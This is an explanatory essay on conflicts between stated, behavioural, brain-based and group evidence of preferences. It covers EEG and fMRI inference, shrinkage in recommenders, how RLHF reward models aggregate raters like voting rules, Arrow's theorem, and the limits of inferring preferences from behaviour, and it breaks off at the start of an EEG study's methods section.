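# Individual and group preferences in conflict, and which of them an AI system should learn from

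## Three kinds of evidence about what a person wants

In philosophy and economics, a person prefers one thing to another if she ranks it higher from her own point of view, whatever its merits for anybody else (this is roughly the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, 2006). Much everyday software relies on guesses about such rankings. Recommender systems choose the films, songs or posts shown to each user, and developers train chatbots to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Developers can gather three kinds of evidence about any one user: what she says she wants, how her behaviour and her brain respond, and what people like her prefer. Personalisation, or adapting a system to an individual user, can draw on all three, though the use of brain recordings remains largely experimental.

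Suppose Ruth watches a film on a streaming service while wearing a headband that records her brain's electrical activity. Afterwards she gives the film two stars out of five. A classifier, a program that has learned from earlier recordings to sort her brain responses into "liked" and "disliked", labels this one "liked". Her closest friends, who usually share her taste, love the film. Should the service offer her the sequel?

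A recommender built on ratings would drop the sequel, and one built on the headband or the friends would put it at the top of her screen. Treating this as two votes against one assumes that the three sources measure the same thing and that their errors are independent, and either assumption could be wrong.

Ruth's two stars are a *stated preference*, which is what a person says she wants in a rating, a survey answer or an instruction. If she had switched the film off after ten minutes, or watched it twice, the service would also have a *revealed preference*, meaning what her choices suggest she wants. The headband provides evidence of an *implicit preference*, which someone infers from responses the person did not offer as a report, such as brain activity, gaze or reaction time. Her friends' verdict is a *group preference*, which is either what most of her peer group favours or the average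 of their preferences. Revealed and implicit preferences both come from watching Ruth instead of asking her, but she doesn't choose the voltage at her scalp the way she chooses whether to stop a film.

Since the 1930s, psychologists have studied the difference between what people say and what they do, known as the attitude-behaviour gap. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, points out that behaviour, like speech, can be misleading evidence of what people want, because circumstances limit their choices and a choice may trade one value away for another.

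### What a preference might be

Some economists treat a preference as only a disposition to choose. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice and dropping all mention of mental states, though most economists did not go that far. On this view, no evidence of Ruth's preference is better than her viewing history. Her star rating is just more behaviour, and the headband and the friends matter only to the extent that they help predict what she will pick next.

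Choices are hard to interpret without some idea of what the person was thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who can take the last apple in the bowl or nothing. She takes nothing, but she would have taken the apple if the bowl had also held an orange. The sensible explanation is that she thinks it impolite to take the last piece of fruit. Someone who inferred her preferences from her choices alone would have to conclude that the presence of an orange she doesn't want makes her prefer an apple to nothing. People also have preferences that no choice could reveal, such as which prize they would rather win in a lottery.

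Because of cases like these, other philosophers hold that a preference is an evaluative attitude, a state of mind that helps to cause choices along with beliefs, manners and much else. This view favours the stated preference, since Ruth has a kind of access to her own mind that nobody else has, though she can still be wrong about it. Brain responses are also evidence about the attitude, but less direct.

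A third account ties preference to what is good for the person, so the best evidence depends on what her good consists of. If it is a mental state such as happiness, outsiders can in principle assess it, and the headband and the experience of similar people both count for more. If it is the satisfaction of her wishes, what she says is again the best evidence, usually corrected for wishes based on false information. Nobody has an easy way to work out what she would want if she were fully informed and thinking clearly.

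The word "preference" may have two meanings. In *On Sense and Preference*, Fanciullo starts from an example by the philosopher Daniel Hausman, in which Jill drinks water with dinner because she promised her husband to stay sober. She preferred wine in the sense that it attracted her, but she preferred water in the sense that she was most moved to drink it, all things considered. Fanciullo calls the first a genuine preference and the second a behavioural one, and argues that only behavioural preferences are closely connected with choice and only genuine ones with welfare. The same distinction applies to people who loathe the dentist but go anyway. It might also apply to Ruth, who was attracted to the film but would rather not spend her evenings on films like it. Which of these is her true preference is an ethical question that no recording can settle.

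### Forecasting a choice and having the right to act on it

Every such conflict raises two questions. The *prediction question* is which source best predicts what a person will choose or enjoy. The *authority question* is which source a system should act on when the sources disagree.

These kinds of evidence can conflict. Suppose that in January Jill told a restaurant's ordering app to leave wine off her orders because of the promise, but on most Fridays since then she has added a glass by hand. Her order history now predicts her Friday orders better than her instruction does, and a manager deciding how many bottles to stock should use it. But that doesn't by itself justify the app adding wine without asking her. By overriding her instruction so often, she may have in effect withdrawn it, or she may keep breaking a promise she still means to keep. The order history would look the same in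 either case, and asking her takes little effort.

An inference from brain data deserves attention only if it is accurate. But an instruction is not a forecast, so a poor forecasting record does not by itself cancel it. Chandler (2025), in *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data*, argues that people should compare brain-based techniques in courts and clinics with the flawed methods already in use, not with perfection. Yet she allows that a technique could do better than those methods and still be wrong to adopt, for instance because it replaces a judgement that ordinary people can follow with an opaque technical procedure. A person who learns to defer to readings of her own brain may also come to doubt her own perceptions.

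### How the sources can disagree

Each pattern of disagreement has harmless explanations and at least one that should worry whoever runs the system.

| Pattern | Two innocent explanations | A troubling explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Her report against her brain response and the group | She rated the film's craft or message, not her enjoyment. Or the film grips nearly everyone, and the classifier cannot separate attention from liking. | She enjoys such films and is trying to give them up, so a system that follows her response works against her. |
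| Her report and brain response against the group | Her taste is unusual. Or the service has assigned her to the wrong peer group. | The service promoted the film so heavily that it helped to create the group's liking, and it now steers her the same way. |
| Her report and the group against her brain response | The recording was noisy. Or researchers trained the classifier on other people and it does not fit her. | She repeats her friends' opinion because differing from them makes her uneasy. |
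| All three apart | The measurements concern different moments: the viewing, the rating a day later, the friends' memories. Or she has no settled preference and forms one when asked. | The operator can pick whichever answer pays best and call it her preference. |

If the only possible verdicts are "like" and "dislike", at least two of the three sources must agree. All three can differ only when there are at least three options, as when Ruth asks for a comedy, responds most to a thriller and has friends who recommend a documentary. Real recommenders are closer to this second case because they rank thousands of items.

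Research supports several of these explanations. Chandler lists the ordinary ways self-reports fail. People can lack insight (a drowsy driver may not notice the drowsiness), hide what they fear others will condemn, or be sincere but mistaken. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that preferences come in layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to abstract values. A rating and a brain response may therefore both be accurate but reflect different layers. Kanwal and Tran also review decades of experiments in which people formed their preferences when asked about them. People who hear a medical treatment's survival rate find it more appealing than people who hear the matching death rate, and rankings change depending on whether the experimenter asks for a choice, a rating or a price. In such cases, people may have had no preference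 before they were asked.

*Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* (Cao and Reimann, 2020) summarises a brain-scan study in which listeners shifted their ratings of songs toward the songs' popularity ratings. The researchers attributed the shift to anxiety about differing from others, since the listeners' liking for the songs did not itself seem to change. How a brain scan could show anxiety is a separate question.

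### What the headband and the scanner measure

*EEG*, or electroencephalography, records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. When many neurons are active together, they produce tiny voltage changes that the electrodes detect within thousandths of a second. The skull blurs the signal, so EEG gives a poor idea of where in the brain it arose, and blinks and muscle movements can drown it out. Researchers usually present an image or sound many times and average the recordings to isolate the brain's response to it.

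*fMRI* (functional magnetic resonance imaging) measures neural activity less directly, through changes in blood flow. Active neurons draw extra oxygenated blood, which lowers the local share of oxygen-poor haemoglobin, and the scanner detects the magnetic difference. The method covers the whole brain, including deep structures that EEG hardly reaches, but the blood takes seconds to respond and the equipment is expensive. Chandler notes that blood flow can also rise for reasons other than neural activity.

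Neither machine measures liking. To find a sign of it, researchers put people into a known state, for example by showing them things they enjoy, and record their brain activity. Using the sign means reasoning backwards from the activity to the state, which neuroscientists call *reverse inference*. Chandler compares it to reading a smile. Amused people smile, but so do people under stress, so a smile does not prove amusement. *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006), the classic statement of the problem, concluded that such inferences are not deductively valid but can carry some information. They carry more when the activity rarely occurs in other states.

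The evidence is mixed on whether activity in the brain regions that marketers call reward centres shows what a person likes. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* reviews findings that activity in parts of the frontal cortex and in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, follows the value people place on money, smells, faces and natural scenes. These regions are therefore a reasonable place to look for liking. But the lower part of the striatum also responds to jokes, social situations and outcomes that differ from what the person expected, according to *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*. It could therefore respond to a funny, surprising film that Ruth doesn't like. The evidence for anxiety in the music study has the same weakness, since the researchers inferred it partly from activity in regions they associate with arousal and negative feeling.

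Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what selectivity is worth. Suppose, with invented figures, that a certain EEG pattern appears in 80% of Ruth's viewings of films she likes and in 40% of her viewings of films she does not, because suspense produces it too. If she likes half of all films, then

P(likes it, given the pattern) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.67.

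She gave the film two stars. Suppose she likes only one in ten of the films she rates that way. If errors in the rating and the recording are independent, the headband pattern raises the chance that she liked this film from 10% to about 18%. The recording adds information, but she still probably disliked the film. If the pattern appeared in only 5% of the films she dislikes, the chance that she liked this one would be 64%, and the recording would outweigh the rating.

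Researchers commonly base those percentages on self-reports. They show a participant many images, ask which she likes, and train the classifier on her answers. This makes it awkward to use the classifier to correct her. When its output conflicts with one of Ruth's ratings, either she misreported or the classifier is wrong, and researchers can't tell which from the recording alone. Her later behaviour might help them tell, if she seeks out the sequel unprompted.

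*A Sound Prediction*, a study of EEG and music streaming, presents brain research as a way to reveal the "true preferences" that consumers cannot or will not express. There is better evidence for the smaller claim that EEG can help predict preferences. *Brain responses to movie trailers predict individual preferences for movies* (Boksem and Smidts, 2015) collected both stated preferences and EEG from people watching film trailers, and found that the EEG added information that the stated preferences did not provide. Calling that information the viewer's *true* preference would require a theory of what a preference is.

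Leiva, Traver and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling User Preferences via Brain-Computer Interfacing*, are also optimistic about such signals, though they grant that people attend to some things only because they are conspicuous or outrageous. They cite their own group's EEG experiment in Helsinki, where brain responses followed group preference even in participants who reported no such preference. But the signals are faint. In another experiment they describe, thirty-one people looked at images while sensors used infrared light to track blood oxygen near the surface of the brain. Predictions of whether an image was pleasant or unpleasant, based on one person's signals, were right less than 60% of the time on average. Pooling five people raised the figure to 65%.

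Pooling cancels noise, but it also changes the target from Ruth's reaction to the reaction the image usually gets. A classifier trained on other people's brain recordings has a similar defect, because a pattern that holds across a group may not fit an outlier. Chandler discusses this as the group-to-individual problem. If Ruth's headband came with such a classifier, its agreement with her friends would be weak corroboration, because the brain evidence would already reflect other people's reactions. Training the classifier on her own recordings avoids this, but requires her to wear the electrodes for many hours.

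### How a language model learns from ratings

Developers of chatbots mostly work from ratings. They begin with a language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict what comes next. They have it write two answers to the same request, and a human rater picks the better one. After many thousands of such comparisons they train a second program, the *reward model*, to give each answer a score. In the usual version, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

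P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible. The developers then tune the language model to produce answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for changing the model too much. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. One variant, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and tunes the language model directly on the comparisons. In another, some developers let a second AI system do part of the judging.

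Each comparison is a rater's stated preference. The reward model combines these into a group preference, which is then applied to a chatbot user who did not choose the group and may not resemble it. If 70% of raters prefer short answers and 30% prefer long ones, a reward model that has no information about the user will score short answers about 0.85 points higher, and a language model tuned strongly toward that score will give everyone short answers. Li raises the same worry about hospitals, where nurses may learn to prioritize holistic care and patient advocacy, and physicians diagnosis and treatment. Merging their ratings into one score may hide the difference between the two professions.

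## Theory of estimating one person's preferences and merging many people's

A service that knows little about Ruth's preferences usually estimates them partly from other people's. Statistics offers a rule for how much weight to give those other people. Deriving the rule shows that the arithmetic that makes it accurate on average also determines whose preferences it gets wrong.

### Estimating one person from a few ratings

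Suppose the service wants to know how much Ruth enjoys thrillers, on a scale from 0 to 100. Her ratings vary with the film and the evening, so an average of only a few of them is a noisy guide. The average over all subscribers hardly varies, but it describes other people. *Shrinkage* blends the two, moving the estimate for one person toward the group average when her own data are few or noisy:

estimate = w × her own average + (1 − w) × group average.

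The best weight w depends on three quantities. Call the variance between people's true averages τ², the variance of a single rating around its author's true average σ², and the number of ratings n. As a guide to a subscriber's true average, her own ratings have an expected squared error of σ²/n. The group average has an expected squared error of τ². If the noise in her ratings has nothing to do with how unusual she is, the blend's expected squared error is

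w²σ²/n + (1 − w)²τ²,

and setting the derivative to zero gives the minimum at

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

In estimating one person's preferences, her own ratings count for more when there are many of them, when each is reliable, and when people differ widely from one another.

In this example, the group mean is 60, τ = 10, σ = 25, and Ruth's own ratings average 40. The "typical error" below is the square root of the expected squared error across all subscribers.

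| Her ratings so far | Weight on her own average | Estimate for Ruth | Typical error, own average alone | Typical error, group average alone | Typical error, blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 57 | 25 | 10 | 9.3 |
| 6 | 0.49 | 50 | 10.2 | 10 | 7.1 |
| 60 | 0.91 | 42 | 3.2 | 10 | 3.1 |

The group average carries as much weight as σ²/τ² extra ratings, here 6.25, so six ratings move Ruth's estimate about halfway from the group average to her own. One rating of 40 moves it by only three points, because most people who give a single rating of 40 are ordinary subscribers who saw a poor film. In every row, the blended estimate is more accurate than either average alone.

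That is an average over subscribers, though, and Ruth may not be typical. Suppose her true average is 40, two standard deviations below the group's. After six ratings the blend will put her at about 50, and the error will not cancel out across films, since it always runs toward the group. The blend serves a person worse than her own ratings would whenever the square of her distance from the group mean exceeds 2τ² + σ²/n, which is true of Ruth from her fourth rating on. If tastes follow a bell curve, it is true of about 8% of subscribers with six ratings. A developer who checks only the average error will not notice them, because that error falls when the service adopts the blend.

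Shrinkage does worse still when the group consists of two camps. Suppose half the subscribers have a true average of 85 for thrillers and the other half 35. The mean is again 60, but it is wrong by 25 points for every subscriber. Ruth's first four ratings average 40. With τ and σ both at 25, the shrinkage rule estimates 44 for her. But she almost certainly belongs to the lower camp, so a method that modeled both camps would estimate 35, which is farther from the group mean than her own average.

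A good overall fit can hide this kind of mistake. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a hypothetical case in which one group chooses option A 80% of the time and an equally large group chooses it 20% of the time. A model that swaps the two rates still correctly predicts 50% overall, but is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points. Comparing Ruth with a narrower group can help, but Wu and Bodhwani note that a survey may contain few people of a given age, gender and religion, which makes the average for such a group uncertain.

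*Collaborative filtering*, a common method in recommender systems, lets the ratings themselves reveal who resembles whom. The simplest version finds subscribers whose past ratings resemble Ruth's and predicts her reaction to a new film from theirs, with the closest matches counting most. Another version, matrix factorisation, describes each person and each film by a short list of numbers. One of the numbers may turn out to track suspense, although nobody told the program what suspense is. The predicted rating is

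overall average + the person's offset + the film's offset + the match between their two lists,

where the match is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers. Training picks the values that best reproduce the known ratings, with a penalty on large values.

That penalty is shrinkage in another form. Ignore everything except Ruth's offset b, and training minimises the squared errors in her ratings plus λb², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

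b = n/(n + λ) × (her own average − the overall average),

and with λ = σ²/τ² this is the shrinkage rule exactly. While Ruth has few ratings, her numbers stay near zero and she gets the typical subscriber's recommendations. As they accumulate, the program can place her among people who enjoy suspense and dislike gore, so it copes with camps better than a single group average does. But it always borrows from someone. It has no way to anticipate the private component of her liking, the part that she shares with nobody.

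All of this concerns the prediction question. Shrinkage treats a rating as a noisy measurement of a hidden quantity, which is reasonable for star ratings but not for an instruction. If Ruth asks the service once to stop showing her thrillers, other people's fondness for thrillers is no reason to give her request only 14% of its full weight.

### How pooled comparisons become a vote

Training a reward model on many raters' comparisons adjusts its scores to predict which of two answers a rater will pick. When raters disagree, no single set of scores can predict every rater's choices, so training also merges their preferences into a compromise, which amounts to using a voting rule.

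Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a standard reward model ranks options by *Borda count*. This voting rule gives each candidate a point for every rival a voter ranks below it. Here, an option's score is the average rate at which it wins its comparisons with the others. The paper uses *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't available to the reward model. This includes not only the rater's identity but also her mood, her mistakes and the instructions she worked under, so the result can apply to a single person whose preferences shift from day to day.

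The theorem assumes that raters supply unlimited comparisons, that each pair of options is equally likely to come up, and that the model can give each option any score. It covers only the order of the scores, which a mild penalty on large scores does not change.

The proof uses a condition that holds at the best fit. If we ignore the penalty, the model's predicted win rates for an option add up to the same total as its actual win rates. A higher score means a higher predicted total, so the option with the highest score also has the highest average win rate.

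Suppose 60 raters rank A over B over C, and 40 rank B over C over A. A beats B by 60 to 40 and beats C by 60 to 40. B beats C by 100 to 0. The average win rates are

A: (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6
B: (0.4 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.7
C: (0.4 + 0.0) / 2 = 0.2

so the pooled reward model puts B first, although A wins both of its head-to-head votes. Solving for the scores puts B about 0.31 points above A. The model then predicts that raters will choose B over A about 58% of the time, when in fact 60% of them choose A. It accepts that mistake because it has to fit B's unanimous victory over C with the same score.

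Option C changes the result even though nobody ranks it first and everybody ranks it below B. If the developers had left it out, A would have won. Whoever decides which answers to compare can therefore affect the result without changing any rater's mind. Raters can also affect it by misreporting their preferences. If 21 of the 60 who favour A falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to just under 0.6 and A would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point to the same weakness, which voting researchers have long known about in Borda's rule.

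B may still be the right answer. Everybody ranks B first or second, and 40 people rank A last. If those 40 would suffer badly under A, while the other 60 would hardly notice the change to B, then B is better for the group. But the comparisons don't measure how much anyone cares.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can recover the average benefit from votes alone. If half the raters would gain 3 units from switching to option B and the other half would lose 1, the switch is good on average. If half would gain 1 and the other half would lose 3, it is bad on average. Both populations split their votes evenly, so no algorithm that uses only votes can tell them apart. The average benefit and the Borda count always agree in some special cases, such as when the hidden influences amount to the same kind of random noise for every option.

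Their practical example is a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US government aid for students from low-income families. The reward model learns that users dislike the subject. If the chatbot leaves it out, low-income students miss information they badly need, just to save the majority a small annoyance.

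### Scoring the disagreement

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, *distributional preference learning*, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. In one version the model learns a mean and a variance for each answer. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is then

Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(variance of A + variance of B)),

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns a standardised lead into a probability. A second version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. In both, a wide spread suggests that raters disagree about the answer, or that something the model cannot see affects their verdicts.

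The researchers tested the method on a dataset in which raters had judged some chatbot answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Because the standard could be inferred from the type of request, they had a language model relabel half the data by the opposite standard. They then trained reward models on the mixture without revealing which standard lay behind each label. The method still detected the conflict. In the mean-and-variance version, the answers themselves accounted for 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% when training used only the helpfulness labels and 77% with only the harmlessness labels.

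The researchers next used 187 pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, requests designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm. A standard reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of the pairs. For the ten-score version, the figure was 32% when the researchers compared average scores. It fell to 13% when they instead ranked answers by the bottom 1% of their range, with accuracy at judging helpfulness about two points below the standard model's. The improvement therefore came from the researchers' choice to rank answers cautiously, which the method allows but does not require.

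The same choice arises in the example with 60 and 40 raters. A mean-and-variance model can match all three win rates arbitrarily closely by giving B and C narrow ranges, with B just above C, and A a wide range centred somewhat higher. A developer who maximises the mean will then pick A, while one who maximises the tenth percentile, to protect the people who dislike an answer most, will pick B. The raters' comparisons give no reason to prefer either policy.

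A wide range of scores also doesn't show who disagrees, or whether the cause is conflicting values or careless rating. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open when their method recovers the true spread of opinion. The formula also treats the scores of two answers as independent draws, but a rater who loves one comedy will probably like another.

### Arrow's theorem and the rules hidden in training

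Any replacement for Borda count that also uses only rankings is limited by a result the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. He considered procedures that turn any collection of individual rankings of three or more options into a single consistent group ranking, and he set three requirements. First, if everybody ranks A over B, the group must too. Second, the group's order of A and B must depend only on how individuals order those two. Third, no one person's ranking may always prevail. No procedure for a finite number of voters meets all three. Borda count breaks the second, as the example of option C showed. Majority voting on each pair satisfies the second but can fail to produce a ranking. If one voter ranks A over B over C, another B over C over A, and a third C over A over B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Reliable information about the strength of preferences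 would make it possible to avoid Arrow's result, but pairwise comparisons do not supply it.

A developer must therefore give something up, and the choice of training formula determines what that is. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes the formula that training minimises as an implicit rule for merging preferences, which designers may adopt without noticing. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) matches common training formulas to the voting rules they imitate and constructs new formulas for two other rules, Copeland's and Kemeny's. Copeland's rule counts only whether an option wins each pairwise contest, so the formula for it gives almost no extra credit for a larger margin once a win is clear. The paper tests it on artificial data, and how well it would train a large chatbot is unknown.

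Another approach, Nash learning from human feedback, doesn't use scores. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) defines it for preferences that run in a circle. Developers look for a way of answering that raters would choose at least half the time against any other. For the three voters above, that means picking each option a third of the time. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) note in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that this method coincides with an old voting rule, maximal lotteries.

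Applied to the example with 60 and 40 raters, these rules give different results:

| Rule | How it merges the comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count (standard reward model) | Averages each option's win rate | B |
| Copeland | Counts pairwise contests won minus contests lost | A |
| Kemeny | Picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons | A, then B, then C |
| Maximal lottery (Nash learning) | Finds a mix of options that no rival beats on average | A |
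| Random dictatorship | Follows one rater drawn at random | A with 60% probability, B with 40% |

Real reward models cannot give every possible answer its best-fitting score, which causes another problem. A simple reward model scores an answer by adding up its features, each multiplied by a fixed weight. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that such a model can rank one answer above another even when everyone prefers the second. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) restates the theorem, which covers the standard training formula and a broad family of others.

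Hollender and Kraiczy use a two-rater example to explain how it can happen. In everyday terms, suppose one rater values warmth and accuracy equally, and the other wants only less warmth. They disagree about most answers, and the best compromise on those disputes may be a score that rewards warmth alone. An editor then makes a tiny change to one answer, which loses a little warmth and gains slightly more in accuracy. Both raters prefer the new version, but its score goes down. Training does little to prevent this because the penalty for misranking two such similar versions is almost zero.

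A more flexible model does not necessarily fix the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure can persist when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, and in small neural networks of any fixed width with suitably limited weights. They could restore unanimity for the simple additive model only in an idealised setting, where the differences between compared answers are equally large and spread evenly in all directions. Their results matter most where a few written principles act as the voters, as in training methods that judge answers by helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, because thousands of human raters hardly ever agree unanimously.

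A developer could instead learn each person's preferences separately and then merge them openly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) analyses this approach for the case where each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features. Under that assumption, a single list of numbers summarises everything a system does that matters to anyone, and each person's welfare is her own weighted sum of those numbers. A developer can then maximise total welfare while explicitly limiting how much any person or group may lose.

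Their framework also identifies procedures in which nobody gains by lying. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that if three or more options can win, any voting rule that doesn't use chance either lets some voter gain by lying or gives one voter the whole decision. A random dictatorship avoids this result by drawing one rater at random and following her answers. A rater's answers matter only if she is drawn, and in that case she does best by answering honestly.

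A random dictatorship requires only the chosen rater's choices, but maximising total welfare requires knowing how strongly each person feels. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that people choose more consistently when they care more, which lets a developer infer the strength of people's preferences from the consistency of their choices. But a careful rater with mild preferences and a careless one with strong preferences can produce the same record of choices.

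Some AI systems don't need a single group ranking. A chatbot can describe the range of opinion on a question or adopt a perspective that the user specifies, which are two of the aims that Wu and Bodhwani distinguish. It can also give each user the style of answer they prefer. Merging preferences is harder to avoid when the answer given to one person affects others. Amartya Sen's liberal paradox shows that even letting each person decide their own affairs can conflict with a preference that everyone shares.

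### What behaviour cannot reveal

So far we have treated a rating or a choice as a preference plus random noise. People also make systematic mistakes, such as procrastinating, misjudging odds and giving in to temptation. An observer who assumes that all of this behavior reflects their preferences will conclude that they want things they later regret.

Inferring preferences from behaviour is difficult even when the person makes no mistakes. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result for an expert whose behaviour fits the usual model of near-optimal choice. Suppose an observer credits her with an extra reward for reaching a certain situation and an equal penalty for starting from it, suitably adjusted for delay. Her best course of action stays the same, so the observer cannot tell from her behaviour whether the extra rewards exist. Lazzati and Metelli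 (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose considering every set of preferences that fits the evidence and choosing the action whose worst case is least bad.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the problem is far more serious if the person may be irrational. They generously assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation. They model her as a *reward function*, which records how much she wants each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all her reasoning, habits and biases. Any combination of the two that produces her behaviour fits the evidence.

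Suppose Ruth puts on a thriller every Friday. At least four combinations fit:

- She loves thrillers and is good at getting what she loves.
- She wants nothing, and her planner runs through a fixed routine regardless.
- She wants only to do whatever she in fact does, and her planner always takes the most rewarding action available.
- She hates thrillers, and her planner reliably picks what she wants least.

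Any reward function can fit any behaviour, given a suitable planner (the process that turns rewards into actions). For example, if we change the sign of every reward and make the planner seek low rewards instead of high ones, the behaviour stays exactly the same. Asking a person what she wants does not solve this, because her answer is also behaviour, and her planner might make her say the opposite of what she wants.

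Scientists normally reject such contrived explanations by preferring the simplest one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given combination. The absurd combinations are very simple by that measure. A program that generates Ruth's behaviour needs only a few extra lines to represent her as wanting nothing and behaving that way. Reversing both signs takes only a few characters, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish her preferences from their opposite.

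They also argue, less formally, that the sensible combination is longer than the absurd ones because it has to specify which parts of her behaviour are mistakes. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account must classify that influence as a bias and a willingness to pay more for better chocolate as a taste, although the behaviour alone does not show which is which.

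A system that acts on its best guess could therefore do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the system does, some compatible reward function makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss. The kind of caution Lazzati and Metelli recommend gives little protection here, because it is always possible that the person wants the reverse.

One objection is that the same argument would apply to physics, where Occam's razor works. Physicists could describe the history of the universe as simple laws acting on a starting point, or as a list of events with no laws. They could also insert two errors that cancel out. Occam's razor works despite this freedom, so perhaps it works for preferences too. The objection has some force against the informal part of the argument. Ruth's biases are complicated, but it doesn't follow that a shorter program could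 generate her behaviour without representing them. The shortest description of her behaviour might include her real wants and real biases.

It has less force against the double reversal. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later post by one of the paper's two authors, draws a comparison with a rival to general relativity that makes identical predictions. Nobody needs to choose between those theories, because both predict equally well. Two opposite accounts of what Ruth wants also make identical predictions, but a service that tries to please her will do opposite things depending on which it accepts. The prediction question is therefore separate from the authority question here, since even a perfect forecast of everything Ruth will do doesn't determine what the service should do for her.

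Another reply is that people infer each other's wants every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*. One could be that people usually mean what they say, and another could be that a person who shouts with a red face is angry. *preferences as an instinctive stance* develops the idea by comparing it with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we treat things as having beliefs and desires in order to predict them. People also attribute preferences to others in order to work out how to satisfy them.

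People share these assumptions only up to a point. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and gambling experiments in which people disagreed about which choice was rational and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. Programmers who build such assumptions into a system must decide whose to use. In practice, a few mild assumptions may help a lot. Assuming that Ruth is not set against her own interests rules out the reversed account, but it does not settle ordinary hard cases, such as whether Jill's Friday glass of wine is a lapse or a change of mind.

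### Would looking inside the brain help?

The theorem is about behaviour, but a brain recording contains more information than behaviour does. Armstrong and Mindermann explore this with an example from poker. Alice holds a strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and have calculated from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that he holds the unlikely pair. She would call in either case, even though the two goals are opposites.

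If Alice were a computer program, reading her code might settle the matter. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it exceeded 50%. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below 50%. A reader could therefore tell the two versions apart even though they act the same way here, as long as the labels in the code mean what they appear to mean.

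Researchers have to label brain activity themselves, with the help of people's own reports and choices, as when they train a classifier like the one for Ruth's headband. They therefore rely on normative assumptions of the kind that the theorem shows to be necessary, such as the assumption that people's reports about pleasure are mostly true.

Brain data can still narrow the possibilities. If recordings of Ruth's brain showed that she weighs up several films before choosing the thriller, it would be hard to believe that she follows a fixed routine.

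## An EEG experiment in which brain responses followed the group

Brain recordings would matter most where they disagree with what a person says. In *Contradicted by the Brain* (2022, in print 2023), Davis, Spapé and Ruotsalo looked for such disagreements by recording EEG while 31 volunteers at the University of Helsinki judged the attractiveness of faces. Even among the faces a volunteer had rejected, the volunteer's brain responded differently to those that were popular with the others. A classifier detected this difference in about half of the people they could test. The paper concludes that brain responses can contradict what people say they like. But the data could look much the same if the volunteers had answered honestly and their brain responses were ordinary.

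### What the volunteers did

The volunteers were 18 men and 13 women with an average age of 28. Eighteen said they preferred women, eight preferred men, and five had no preference. They looked at 240 faces, half male and half female, generated by a computer program that had learned from photographs of celebrities. The researchers used invented faces because recognising a face can change the brain's response to it, whether or not the viewer finds it attractive.

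The faces appeared in streams of 60, at two per second. Before each stream, the volunteers picked the least attractive of four other faces, which focused them on the task. They then silently counted the faces they found attractive, reported the count, and picked out those faces from a display of small pictures.

Each volunteer saw every face six times, twice in each of three blocks. A face's rating, from 0 to 3, was the number of times the volunteer had selected it. That scale implies one chance to select each face per block, as Davis, Spapé and Ruotsalo (2021) describe in *Collaborative Filtering with Preferences Inferred from Brain Signals*. The later paper describes a selection after every stream, which would allow up to six. Either way, the rating measures how consistently a volunteer selected a face, not how strongly she felt about it.

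### Event-related potentials

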